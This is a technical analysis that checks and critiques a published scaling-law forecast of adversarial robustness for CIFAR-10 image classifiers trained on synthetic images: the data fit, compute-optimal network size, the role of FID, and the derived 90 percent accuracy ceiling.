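For the first row of the table, Bartoldson and colleagues left out every run in which a network with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million images with an FID below 10. Four of the eight networks and three of the five dataset sizes fall in those ranges, so the rule removed 12 of the 40 runs available for fitting the five constants and left 28. Across the whole grid, the rule covers 52 runs.

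The reason they give is that small networks underfit large, high-quality datasets. When trained on the most images, WideResNet-28-4 had a higher loss than their formula predicted. They chose not to add a term for this, since published adversarial training rarely uses far too much data for a network's size. They also changed the batch size and learning rate at the 10-million-image cut, so those settings could explain part of the misfit.

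Dropping data that a formula fits badly makes any fit look better than it is. Here the effect on the constants is small, with a floor of 0.49 instead of 0.48 (second row of the table). This is less reassuring than it seems, because the Huber function already limits the influence of runs that fit badly.

The team works at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), and its public code release, *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024), covers the derivation of the scaling laws, so others can check the fitting method. That method has a mixed record. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), the research organisation Epoch AI refitted the language-model formula and found the original constants inconsistent with how Chinchilla itself was trained.

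### The compute-optimal split

With a fixed budget, a larger network means fewer images. The best split follows from minimising the reducible loss while 7822 × N × D stays constant. At the minimum, a 1 percent larger network must bring the same gain as 1 percent more images, which gives the condition

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this with the budget gives the compute-optimal sizes:

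$$N^* = G\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Take a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, a little less than the record run of 2024 used. The ratio αA / βB is 1.606 / 2.275 = 0.706, and raising it to the power 1 / 0.47 gives G = 0.477. The budget divided by 7,822 is 1.28 × 10^17. Raising this to the power 0.23 / 0.47 = 0.489 gives 2.35 × 10^8, and multiplying by G gives N* ≈ 112 million parameters. Dividing 1.28 × 10^17 by N* gives D* ≈ 1.14 billion images. N* grows as the budget to the power 0.49 and D* as the budget to the power 0.51, so network and dataset should grow at about the same rate, as in the Chinchilla study.

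The minimum is very flat. The next table shows other ways of spending the same 10^21 FLOPs.

| Parameters | Images | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 4.6 billion | 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.649 |
| 56 million | 2.3 billion | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.642 |
| 112 million | 1.1 billion | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.640 |
| 224 million | 570 million | 0.066 | 0.096 | 0.642 |
| 448 million | 285 million | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.648 |

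Doubling or halving the best network size raises the predicted loss by only 0.002. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' conversion from loss to accuracy, that is about 0.15 points of robust accuracy, only slightly more than the spread Wang and colleagues saw between repeated runs. No experiment of this size could locate the best network size precisely. Rounding the exponents also changes the estimate, because values that round to 0.24 and 0.23 give best sizes anywhere from about 80 million to 155 million parameters.

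Image quality shifts the optimum as well. For images with an FID of 1.65, the best in the study, the optimum at 10^21 FLOPs is about 200 million parameters and 640 million images. That is about 3 images per parameter, compared with 10 for perfect images.

None of the runs kept for the fit comes close to these ratios. The highest is 1.7 images per parameter, for the smallest network on 10 million images, and no network above 100 million parameters exceeds 0.8. Bartoldson and colleagues dropped the runs with more images per parameter. The compute-optimal split is therefore extrapolated beyond the fitted range of images per parameter, even at compute budgets that the grid covers.

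The dropped runs, which trained small networks on large datasets, did worse than the formula predicts, so the true optimum may be a larger network with fewer images. But fitting the constants to all the runs gives an optimum of 113 million parameters at 10^21 FLOPs, practically the same as the fit without them.

### Trading size for compute

A developer may want a network smaller than the optimum, because training happens once but every later classification costs compute in proportion to N. To keep the same loss, the smaller network has to see more images. If its size is ω_N times the optimum, it needs ω_D times as many images, where

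$$\omega_D = \left(1 - \left(\omega_N^{-\alpha} - 1\right)\frac{A/N^{*\alpha}}{B/D^{*\beta}}\right)^{-1/\beta}$$

At the optimum, the last fraction is always β/α = 0.96, whatever the budget or the quality of the images. The trade is therefore the same everywhere:

| Network size relative to optimum | Images needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 times | 1.41 times |
| 2 | 0.55 times | 1.10 times |
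| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.3 times | 1.14 times |
| 1/4 | 7.9 times | 1.97 times |
| 1/8 | 67 times | 8.4 times |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size needs about 10 percent more training compute to reach the same loss. Their published constants give 14 percent, and the 10 percent figure fits a network twice the optimal size. Either increase is small given that the half-size network halves the compute for each classification. The extra training compute rises steeply as the network shrinks further, and below about a twentieth of the optimal size no number of training images is enough to match the optimal run, because the model term alone exceeds that run's entire reducible loss.

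The bottom rows of the table are the least reliable. They describe small networks trained on very large datasets, where measured losses were higher than the formula predicts, so the table probably understates the penalty for shrinking a network to a quarter or an eighth of its size.

### Why the earlier record model was too large

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to beat the record of 70.69 percent robust accuracy, which Wang and colleagues had set with a WideResNet-70-16 of 267 million parameters. That network trained for 2,000 passes of 50,000 images, or 100 million images seen, which took 2.1 × 10^20 FLOPs. Wang and colleagues chose WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16 because these were the two most common networks on RobustBench, and did not fit the model's size to the training budget.

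For that budget and images with an FID of 1.65, the compute-optimal split is about 93 million parameters and 290 million images. The record network was 2.9 times as large as this fitted optimum and was trained on about a third as many images. It was also larger than optimal under the two other approaches.

According to the trade-off formula, a network 2.9 times too large needs about 23 percent more compute than the optimal one to reach the same loss, so the optimal one needs about 19 percent less than the oversized one. Bartoldson and colleagues report matching the earlier record with 20 percent less training compute. With the same compute as the earlier record, they beat it, using a network that LLNL describes as three times smaller and trained on three times more data.

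The calculation is only approximate for this run because the formula describes networks trained on synthetic images used once each. The record run also trained on real photographs, and it used each of its 50 million synthetic images 1.6 times on average. Real images are better training data than synthetic ones, but repeating the same real images 400 times helps less than using new ones, and the formula accounts for neither effect.

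## How synthetic-data quality enters the fit

In the formula L(N, D), all training images count equally, so its constants describe only one image source. A better image generator could lower the floor E. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted a forecast that did not depend on the generators of 2024, so they added FID as a third input alongside model size and dataset size. They forecast a ceiling near 90 percent by setting FID to 0, which is lower than the FID of any images they trained on.

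### The seven image sources

A diffusion model that takes fewer steps makes larger corrections at each step and leaves more errors in the image, so changing the number of steps is a simple way to control image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues ran one generator, the EDM model of Karras and colleagues, with five step counts and also used two other generators.

| Generator | Steps | FID | Images (millions) |
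|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 |
| DG | 20 | 1.65 | 100 |

PFGM++ (Poisson Flow Generative Model) uses equations from electrostatics. It treats the training images as electric charges and moves a random starting point along the resulting field lines until it becomes an image. DG (discriminator guidance) adds to a diffusion model a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. At each step, this network's gradient is used to make the image look more real.

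Better images take longer to generate. Wang and colleagues needed 10.9 hours on four Nvidia A100 GPUs to generate 5 million EDM images with 20 sampling steps, and 2.6 hours with 5 steps. At that rate, 100 million images with 20 steps take about 870 GPU-hours. Training their record network took about 2,650 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU, so generating the images would add about a third to the compute, which the forecast doesn't count.

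### Earlier evidence that better generators help

Wang and colleagues varied the number of EDM steps a year earlier. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on 1 million synthetic images mixed with real ones and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Steps | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81 |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03 |

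The reported conclusion that a low FID leads to high clean and robust accuracy is based mostly on results from the worst images. Reducing the FID from 35.54 to 2.48 added 5 points, and reducing it further to 1.82 added half a point. The last three rows differ by at most 0.3 points, not far above the 0.12-point spread between repeated runs.

The size of the gain also depends on the generator. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues kept an older diffusion model and changed only the method that turns its noise into images. The FID fell from 10.06 to 2.98, but robust accuracy rose only from 60.53 to 61.46 percent.

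### Approach 2: two constants that depend on FID

In Approach 2, the floor E and the constant B of the data term both become functions of FID:

$$E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\varepsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.16,\quad \zeta = -0.28$$

The predicted loss is A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′, where B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and the floor is E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16. At an FID of 0, these equal B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. For the DG images, with an FID of 1.65, B′ is about 7.5 and the floor is about 0.56.

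Worse images raise the floor because ε is positive. They also shrink the data term because ζ is negative, so adding more of them reduces the loss by less. The next table gives the sum of the floor and the data term. It omits the model term, which does not depend on the images.

| Images | FID 6.79 | FID 1.65 | FID 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.827 | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| 100 million | 0.747 | 0.670 | 0.623 |
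| Unlimited | 0.667 | 0.561 | 0.480 |

With 5 million images, perfect quality lowers the loss by only 0.013 compared with the DG images. With 100 million images it lowers the loss by 0.047, and with unlimited images by 0.081, or about 6 points of robust accuracy. About two fifths of the predicted benefit requires more than 100 million images, the size of the largest datasets in the fit.

The formula also gives an impossible result for small datasets. With 1 million images, it predicts a lower loss for an FID of 1.65 (0.875) than for an FID of 0 (0.892), which would mean that flawed images are better than perfect ones. The smallest run used 5 million images, so a dataset of 1 million is outside the fitted range, but so is an FID of 0.

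The 40 runs behind the five main constants all used DG images, so they alone can determine only the floor (0.56) and B′ (7.5) at an FID of 1.65. The reduction in the floor from 0.56 to 0.48 depends entirely on ε. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated ε and ζ from runs on EDM images with 7, 10 and 20 steps, so the two exponents mainly describe what happens when one generator runs for fewer steps.

They then checked the formula on two sources they had not used for fitting, EDM with 6 steps and PFGM++, and reported accurate predictions for both. EDM with 6 steps produces worse images than any source used in the fit, and the quality of PFGM++ images falls between that of DG and EDM with 20 steps. Neither source tests the formula at FIDs below 1.65, the range the forecast relies on.

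### Approach 3: a bottleneck on the benefit of more images

Approach 2 fits poorly when the data include the worst images, which EDM generated with 5 steps. It gives bad images a smaller B′, but its data term still shrinks as D^−0.23 regardless of image quality. In real training, very bad images soon stop helping because the network has learned the generator's mistakes and more images only repeat them.

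Bartoldson and colleagues therefore tried a third formula. They adapted it from one that Kaplan and colleagues used for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which a small dataset limits the benefit of a larger model. In the new version, poor image quality limits the benefit of more images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E + \varepsilon\,\log(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

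The fitted values are A = 6.0, B = 7,000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22, κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.04. This ε has a different role from the one in Approach 2.

The large bracket adds a term for the number of images, B/D, to one for their quality, Q·FID. With few images, B/D is much the larger term, and the bracket reduces to about 7/D^0.22, an ordinary data term. As D grows, B/D shrinks towards zero and the bracket levels off at (Q·FID)^κ, which only better images can reduce. At an FID of 0, the quality term vanishes and the formula has the same form as Approach 2.

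For each FID, the two parts of the bracket are equal at a particular dataset size. Well beyond that size, extra images hardly help. The next table gives this size and the lowest loss each approach allows with unlimited parameters and images.

| FID | Lowest loss, Approach 2 | Lowest loss, Approach 3 | Images at which the two parts are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.54 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.3 million |
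| 14.26 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 3.7 million |
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 28 million |
| 2.48 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 440 million |
| 1.65 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.3 billion |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 | none |

The top row shows why Approach 2 fails on the worst images. Even the smallest run used 5 million of these images, about 16 times the number at which quality becomes the main limit. Increasing the number from 5 to 30 million lowers the predicted loss by 0.035 in Approach 2 but by only 0.005 in Approach 3. For a network with 100 million parameters, Approach 2 also predicts a loss on these images about 0.15 lower than Approach 3 does.

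Approach 3 has eight constants, one more than Approach 2. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted them to all seven sources at once, together with the run on 300 million pooled images. They report good predictions for every network and source, but they again left out the small networks trained on large, high-quality datasets.

Both approaches describe the runs on good images about equally well. For the largest network on 100 million DG images, they predict losses of 0.731 and 0.738. Bartoldson and colleagues present the two approaches' limits as similar, with an E′ for the PFGM++ images of 0.56 in Approach 2 and 0.55 in Approach 3. But in Approach 3, E′ covers only the last two terms of the formula. The bottleneck adds another 0.07 that no number of images can remove, so the full Approach 3 limit for these images is about 0.63. This agrees with their Approach 3 forecast of a loss of 0.63 at 10^25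 FLOPs. For existing generators, the two limits therefore differ by about 0.07, or 5 points of robust accuracy.

The bottleneck also changes how to allocate a large compute budget. Under Approach 3, the network and the dataset should grow at similar rates at small budgets, as under Approach 2. At large budgets, most of the extra compute should go into the network, because more images of the same quality would help little.

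The difference is smaller at an FID of 0, where the floors are 0.48 and 0.52, about 3 points of robust accuracy apart. In both approaches, the network and dataset grow at nearly equal rates. Bartoldson and colleagues took this agreement as support for their conclusions. It is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would give, because both formulas have the same form at an FID of 0 and were fitted to mostly the same training runs.

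### The step to an FID of 0

Both formulas use FID in the form log(1 + FID). On that scale, the distance from an FID of 1.65 to 0 is nine tenths of the distance from 1.65 to 6.79, the range used to fit ε and ζ.

The 1 in (1 + FID) matters a lot over this distance, and Bartoldson and colleagues chose it in advance instead of fitting it. It keeps the floor above zero at an FID of 0, but so would 0.5 or 2. The next table replaces the 1 with other constants and adjusts E and ε each time so that the floor matches Approach 2 at FIDs of 1.82 and 6.79.

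| Constant in place of 1 | Floor at FID 1.65 | Floor at FID 2.48 | Floor at FID 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.560 | 0.588 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.561 | 0.587 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.561 | 0.586 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.584 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.52 |

At FIDs of 1.65 and 2.48, the five versions differ in loss by at most 0.006, less than 1 percent of a typical loss. They differ more on worse images, by about 0.04 at an FID of 14.26, but Bartoldson and colleagues did not fit Approach 2 to images that bad. At an FID of 0 they differ by 0.13, which corresponds to about 10 points of robust accuracy.

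A second problem is that Bartoldson and colleagues equate an FID of 0 with "unlimited high-quality CIFAR10 examples". The real images in the FID calculation are the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so a generator that only copied them would have an FID of 0 and supply no new data.

Real generators show a mild form of this. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023), settings that made a diffusion model memorise more of its training images tended to give a lower FID. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) found a correlation above 0.95, across entries in a large image-generation competition, between an entry's FID and the distance from its images to the nearest training images. Some correlation is natural, since any good generator makes images close to real ones. But the correlation was also high among the 100 best entries, whose quality people could hardly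 tell apart.

Fresh photographs would not have an FID of 0, because two finite samples from the same source never have exactly the same mean and covariance. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against its training photographs. Several recent generators score below 1.5, although people can still easily tell their images from real ones.

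So 0.48 could be too high or too low as an estimate of the floor for unlimited real photographs. Entering their true FID, which is above 0, would raise the estimate. But real photographs may also contain useful detail that generators miss and FID does not measure, which would lower it.

FID also doesn't measure whether images match their labels, which adversarial training depends on. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) describes CIFAR-10 generators trained on increasing proportions of wrong class labels. With as many wrong labels as correct ones, FID rose only from 3.49 to 3.62, although the images matched their labels less often. Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they generated images with an unconditional version of EDM and labelled them with a separate classifier. Training on those images, which had an FID of 1.96, gave 62.45 percent robust accuracy,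 while class-conditional images with a worse FID of 2.48 gave 62.81 percent.

### Measures that predict robustness better

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, tested whether FID identifies the best training images. They took 1 million images from each of seven CIFAR-10 generators, trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on each set alone, and measured robust accuracy on the real test images. The baseline model, trained on the 50,000 real training images, reached 48.7 percent robust accuracy.

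| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1 |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0 |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5 |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7 |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4 |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4 |

StyleGAN had the best FID but was 8 points behind DDPM, the only diffusion model in the group. WGAN-ALP had the worst FID and came third. For 1 million images, Approach 2 predicts a difference of about 0.1 points between StyleGAN and DDPM images. The other six generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), and Bartoldson and colleagues used no GAN images. FID may well rank the outputs of one diffusion model correctly, but in that case their exponents apply to generators like theirs and not to FID in general.

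Sehwag and colleagues instead proposed a measure called ARC. They train a network to tell synthetic images from real ones while an attacker may alter both, and repeat this with increasing limits on the attack. If the synthetic images are close to the real ones, small alterations make them indistinguishable, so the network's accuracy falls to 50 percent, the level of guessing, at a small attack limit. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50 percent level, so a low value means that the synthetic images are close to the real ones. It ranked all seven generators correctly.

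The idea comes from a theorem in the same work. A classifier's average robustness is the average distance from an image to the nearest alteration that fools the classifier. Under the theorem, this average can differ between synthetic and real images by no more than the distance between the two distributions, calculated class by class. That distance accounts for labels and, unlike FID, depends on more than a mean and a covariance. ARC is only a lower bound on it, so a low ARC does not guarantee that robustness will carry over to real images. Refitting the 2024 scaling law with ARC in place of FID would show how much the predicted ceiling depends on the choice of measure, but nobody has done this.

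FID has also failed to predict robustness to ordinary image damage such as noise and blur. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) tested the claim of Wang and colleagues on images with such damage. It found that redrawing synthetic training images in the style of paintings worsened their FID but made the classifiers trained on them more robust.

### Generators since the fit

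Newer generators have reached FIDs below 1.65. In *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned EDM by training it to distinguish real images from those made by a frozen copy of itself, which lowered its CIFAR-10 FID from 1.79 to 1.30.

With an FID of 1.30, the floor in Approach 2 falls from 0.561 to 0.548, and the lowest possible loss in Approach 3 falls from 0.628 to 0.613. Either change adds about 1 point of robust accuracy with unlimited compute. For 100 million images, Approach 2 predicts a gain of 0.6 points, the same gain it predicts from using about 40 percent more DG images.

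Other work has reduced the computation needed to generate images without improving their quality. *Overclocking Electrostatic Generative Models* (2025) describes a generator in the same family as PFGM++ that reaches an FID of 1.64 in four steps. With either formula, its images have the same floor as the DG images.

Small differences in FID also depend on how researchers calculate it. An EDM baseline in *Semi-Supervised Conditional Diffusion via Label Augmentation* (2026) scores 1.68 on 60,000 generated images, whereas EDM's published score is 1.79 and Bartoldson and colleagues list 1.82. That spread is almost as wide as the gap between Bartoldson and colleagues' best and third-best sources. The same baseline scores 8.44 when FID is calculated separately for each class and then averaged, partly because 6,000 images per class are too few to estimate a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix reliably.

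The lowest FID scores now come from training on FID. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet generator with FID as the loss and reached 0.72, less than half the score of real validation photographs. They also found that the model with the best FID often didn't produce the best-looking images. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for this kind of problem, in which a generator's score improves but its images still differ from real ones in ways the scoring network doesn't detect.

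If a developer optimised images for FID on CIFAR-10 and reached 0.72, the floor in Approach 2 would fall to 0.52, even if the images were no better as training data. The exponents were fitted to images whose FID fell because the generator ran for more steps, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for images optimised for FID.

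## Where the 90 percent ceiling comes from

The fitted formulas predict a loss, which has a floor of 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert loss into robust accuracy. The 90 percent ceiling is the accuracy this line gives at the loss floor.

### The straight line from loss to accuracy

For this step they used only networks trained on DG images, the best source in the study. For each run they took the moment when the test loss was lowest and paired that loss with the PGD-40 accuracy at the same moment. A linear regression through these pairs gave

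$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496 \times L$$

with an R² of 0.98. Reducing the loss by 0.01 therefore adds about 0.75 points of accuracy. For the largest network on 100 million DG images, Approach 2 predicts a loss of 0.731, which the line converts to 71.0 percent. At the floor of 0.48 the line gives 1.2575 − 0.3598 = 0.898, or 89.8 percent.

The line fits well within the measured range. Approach 2's constants imply that the 40 DG runs have losses between about 0.73 and 0.94, and so accuracies between about 55 and 71 percent. Over that range, an R² of 0.98 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the true relation is a straight line, this error makes the ceiling uncertain by only about 0.6 points.

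The forecast also assumes that the line holds for images other than DG, since it applies the line to images with an FID of 0. It may not, because the TRADES loss combines a clean loss and an instability penalty, and better images could change the balance between them. A network with a clean loss of 0.35 and a penalty of 0.07 has a total loss of 0.35 + 5 × 0.07 = 0.70. A network with a clean loss of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.09 has the same total, but the two need not have the same robust accuracy.

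### The ceiling under each fit

The 89.8 percent ceiling comes from one of several fits in the same study. The next table uses the same line to convert the other fits' floors into ceilings, calculated from the published constants.

| Fit | Training images | Loss floor | Ceiling (PGD-40, percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 2, as used for the forecast | FID 0 | 0.48 | 89.8 |
| Approach 2, no runs dropped | FID 0 | 0.49 | 89.0 |
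| Approach 3 | FID 0 | 0.52 | 86.8 |
| Approach 2 | DG, FID 1.65 | 0.561 | 83.7 |
| Approach 3 | DG, FID 1.65 | 0.628 | 78.7 |

AutoAttack accuracy would be about a point lower in every row. Rounding matters little because any floor that rounds to 0.48 gives a ceiling between 89.4 and 90.1 percent.

The published ceiling is the highest in the table. The lowest is 11 points below it and would mean twice as many errors. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues reaches roughly 75 percent under PGD-40, which leaves 4 to 15 points for improvement, depending on the ceiling. The compute needed to gain those points has to be calculated separately.

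With the dropped runs restored, the refitted constants still give 83.7 percent for the DG images, so the 0.8-point difference between the first two rows comes entirely from lowering the FID from 1.65 to 0.

Approach 1 has no row because it has no floor on the loss. At 10^25 FLOPs, it predicts a loss of 0.50 for the PFGM++ images. That loss converts to 88.3 percent, already above Approach 2's ceiling of 83.4 percent for the same images.

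### Other curves through the same points

The lowest loss in the regression is about 0.73. Reaching the floor of 0.48 means extending the line by another 0.25, which is more than the 0.21-wide range of losses it was fitted to. A bend too slight to notice within that range could matter a lot at the floor.

Researchers who forecast the accuracy of language models normally expect a bend. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) converts loss to accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, fitted separately for each task to about 1,400 checkpoints. The reasoning is that a weak model guesses at random and a strong one levels off at 100 percent. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a sigmoid in model scale whose upper limit is itself a fitted constant, so that accuracy can level off lower. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*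 (2024) bends the relation the other way. It models the average error over many tests as

$$\text{error} = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

and under this formula each further reduction in loss removes more errors than the one before.

To find the ceiling each such curve gives, one can match it to the straight line at losses of 0.73 and 0.94, set its accuracy at very high loss to 10 percent (guessing among ten classes), and read off its accuracy at a loss of 0.48.

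| Curve | Largest gap from the line between 0.73 and 0.94 | Accuracy at a loss of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 89.8 |
| Sigmoid that levels off at 100 percent | 0.3 points | 85.1 |
| Sigmoid that levels off at 90 percent | 0.6 points | 82.3 |
| Exponential error | 0.6 points | 97.1 |

None of these curves differs from the line by more than the data points typically do, but the curves' predictions at the loss floor span 15 percentage points. All four rows use the same loss floor, so this uncertainty is in addition to any error in E.

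Language-model forecasts don't settle which shape is right for images. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) agrees with earlier work that accuracy can be difficult to predict from loss, although averages over sets of easy tasks behaved more regularly. CIFAR-10 is a single task with ten classes. The most direct way to find its shape would be to train networks with losses near 0.6 and measure their accuracy. The record network is the closest existing example. If it lies on the line, its loss should be about 0.68, a fifth of the way from the best fitted run to the floor.

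### A loss floor without errors

The line reaches 100 percent accuracy at a loss of 0.34, so it predicts some errors at a loss of 0.48. But a network can have a loss of 0.48 without making any errors. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 62 percent on every test image, and no permitted alteration changes its output. Its clean loss is −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.48, its instability penalty is zero, and it never makes a mistake.

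Networks are unsure of themselves in this way partly because developers train them to be. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100 percent for the correct class with something lower, which discourages overconfidence. Bartoldson and colleagues used a smoothing of 0.1. In the standard version, the target is then 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. A network that always outputs exactly these numbers is right on every attacked image, and its loss against the smoothed targets is

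$$-0.91 \ln 0.91 \;-\; 9 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01 \;=\; 0.50$$

No network can have a lower loss than that against those targets. A network that reaches this minimum has a loss of only −ln 0.91 = 0.09 against the plain labels.

Bartoldson and colleagues list the label smoothing among their training settings but describe the test loss only as the TRADES loss with β = 5, so it is unclear whether the test loss uses smoothed or plain labels. If the labels are smoothed, a perfect network's loss is practically equal to the floor of 0.48. The scaling law would then be compatible with a ceiling of 100 percent, but the line would give that network 88 percent. If the labels are plain, a perfect network's loss is far below the floor, and the line would give it 119 percent. The line can't be right for a perfect network in either case, although with plain labels it might still hold down to a loss of 0.48.

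Experiments suggest that label smoothing can change the loss a lot while barely changing the error rate. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic images. They raised the smoothing from 0.1 to 0.4, which cuts the target for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.64 and raises the lowest possible smoothed loss from 0.50 to 1.44. AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 70.9 and 71.1 percent throughout. A line fitted to loss and error for the lightly smoothed networks would have been badly wrong for the others. WideResNets are more sensitive to smoothing, and Wang and colleagues had found that heavy smoothing made theirs less robust.

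In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues raised β, the weight on the robustness term in the TRADES loss, from 2 to 6. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2 to 93.1 percent, but AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 70.7 and 71.3 percent. So networks with quite different clean accuracy can be about equally robust.

A more basic objection is that the network with the lowest TRADES loss need not be the most robust one. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers with two classes in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They constructed a problem in which one linear classifier labels every attacked point correctly, but minimising the TRADES loss gives a different classifier, whatever the weight between the loss's two terms. The proof covers only linear classifiers and attacks measured by Euclidean distance, so it doesn't show how large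 the effect is for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

Their experiments suggest it is modest. In training without synthetic images, a replacement loss designed to avoid the problem raised a WideResNet-70-16's accuracy from 57.05 to 57.46 percent under AutoAttack and from 85.3 to 86.6 percent on clean images. But the floor E is specific to the TRADES loss, so a different loss would need its own fit and conversion to accuracy.

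### No proof of a limit near 90 percent

CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much too far apart for an attacker to turn them into the same picture. If an attacker could do that, accuracy would have a ceiling, because no classifier could get both images right. The attacker can move each image by 8 steps out of 255 in the colour range, so two images would have to be within 16 steps of each other to become identical. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measures the smallest L-infinity distance between two training images of different classes at 54 steps (0.212 of the colour range), and between a test image and a training image of another class at 56 steps.

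*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by calculating the lowest error any classifier could have against a given attacker. On CIFAR-10 samples, this minimum error stays at zero until the attacker's limit is about 0.2, more than six times the usual limit.

Another approach estimates how fast errors spread. Any real classifier gets some share of clean images wrong, and an attacker can succeed on every image within reach of those errors. If all regions of a given size grow quickly when extended by 8 steps, no imperfect classifier can be robust. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the best possible classifier of this kind would fail on 18.1 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searched over a different family of regions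 and lowered the estimate to 6.3 percent, which raised the limit on robust accuracy from 82 percent to more than 93.7 percent. Almost all of the remaining 6.3 percent is the clean error that the calculation assumes.

These results share the weakness that a classifier can exist without being learnable from examples. Awasthi and colleagues note that it isn't hard to reach 100 percent robust accuracy by also training on the test images. The WideResNets in the scaling study fail because what they learn from the training images doesn't carry over fully to new ones, which a theorem about distances between images does little to explain. The geometric results also don't account for what the altered images look like. An attacked image may no longer show its original class, which would limit accuracy for a different reason. Bartoldson and colleagues took a human test result near 90 percent as support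 for their forecast.

The forecast plateau near 90 percent applies to WideResNets trained with ten-step TRADES on hypothetical images with an FID of 0, and it relies on extending a line well past its last data point. For the best images Bartoldson and colleagues actually had, their constants put the plateau at 79 to 84 percent. Neither figure is a limit for other kinds of network. The largest vision transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 74.97 percent under AutoAttack, 1.3 points above the best WideResNet, and no one has fitted a loss floor for vision transformers.

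## How much compute the fit says is needed

The fitted curve levels off at the ceiling, and the exponents α and β determine how fast it approaches that ceiling as the compute budget grows. Together with the line that converts loss to accuracy, the exponents give a predicted robust accuracy for any number of FLOPs.

### The rate of return

Under the compute-optimal split, N* grows as FLOPs^(β/(α+β)) and D* as FLOPs^(α/(α+β)). Raising N* to the power −α and D* to the power −β gives the same exponent, so the whole reducible loss follows one power law:

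$$L - E \;\propto\; \text{FLOPs}^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad \frac{0.24 \times 0.23}{0.24 + 0.23} = 0.117$$

Ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.117, or 76 percent, of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.117), or about 365, times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 365. The published exponents have only two digits, so the true factor could be between about 320 and 420. The Chinchilla constants for language models give an exponent of 0.154, so halving the reducible loss for those models takes about 90 times the compute.

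Since the conversion to accuracy is a straight line, the distance from the ceiling shrinks at the same rate as the reducible loss. For images with an FID of 0, the published constants reduce to

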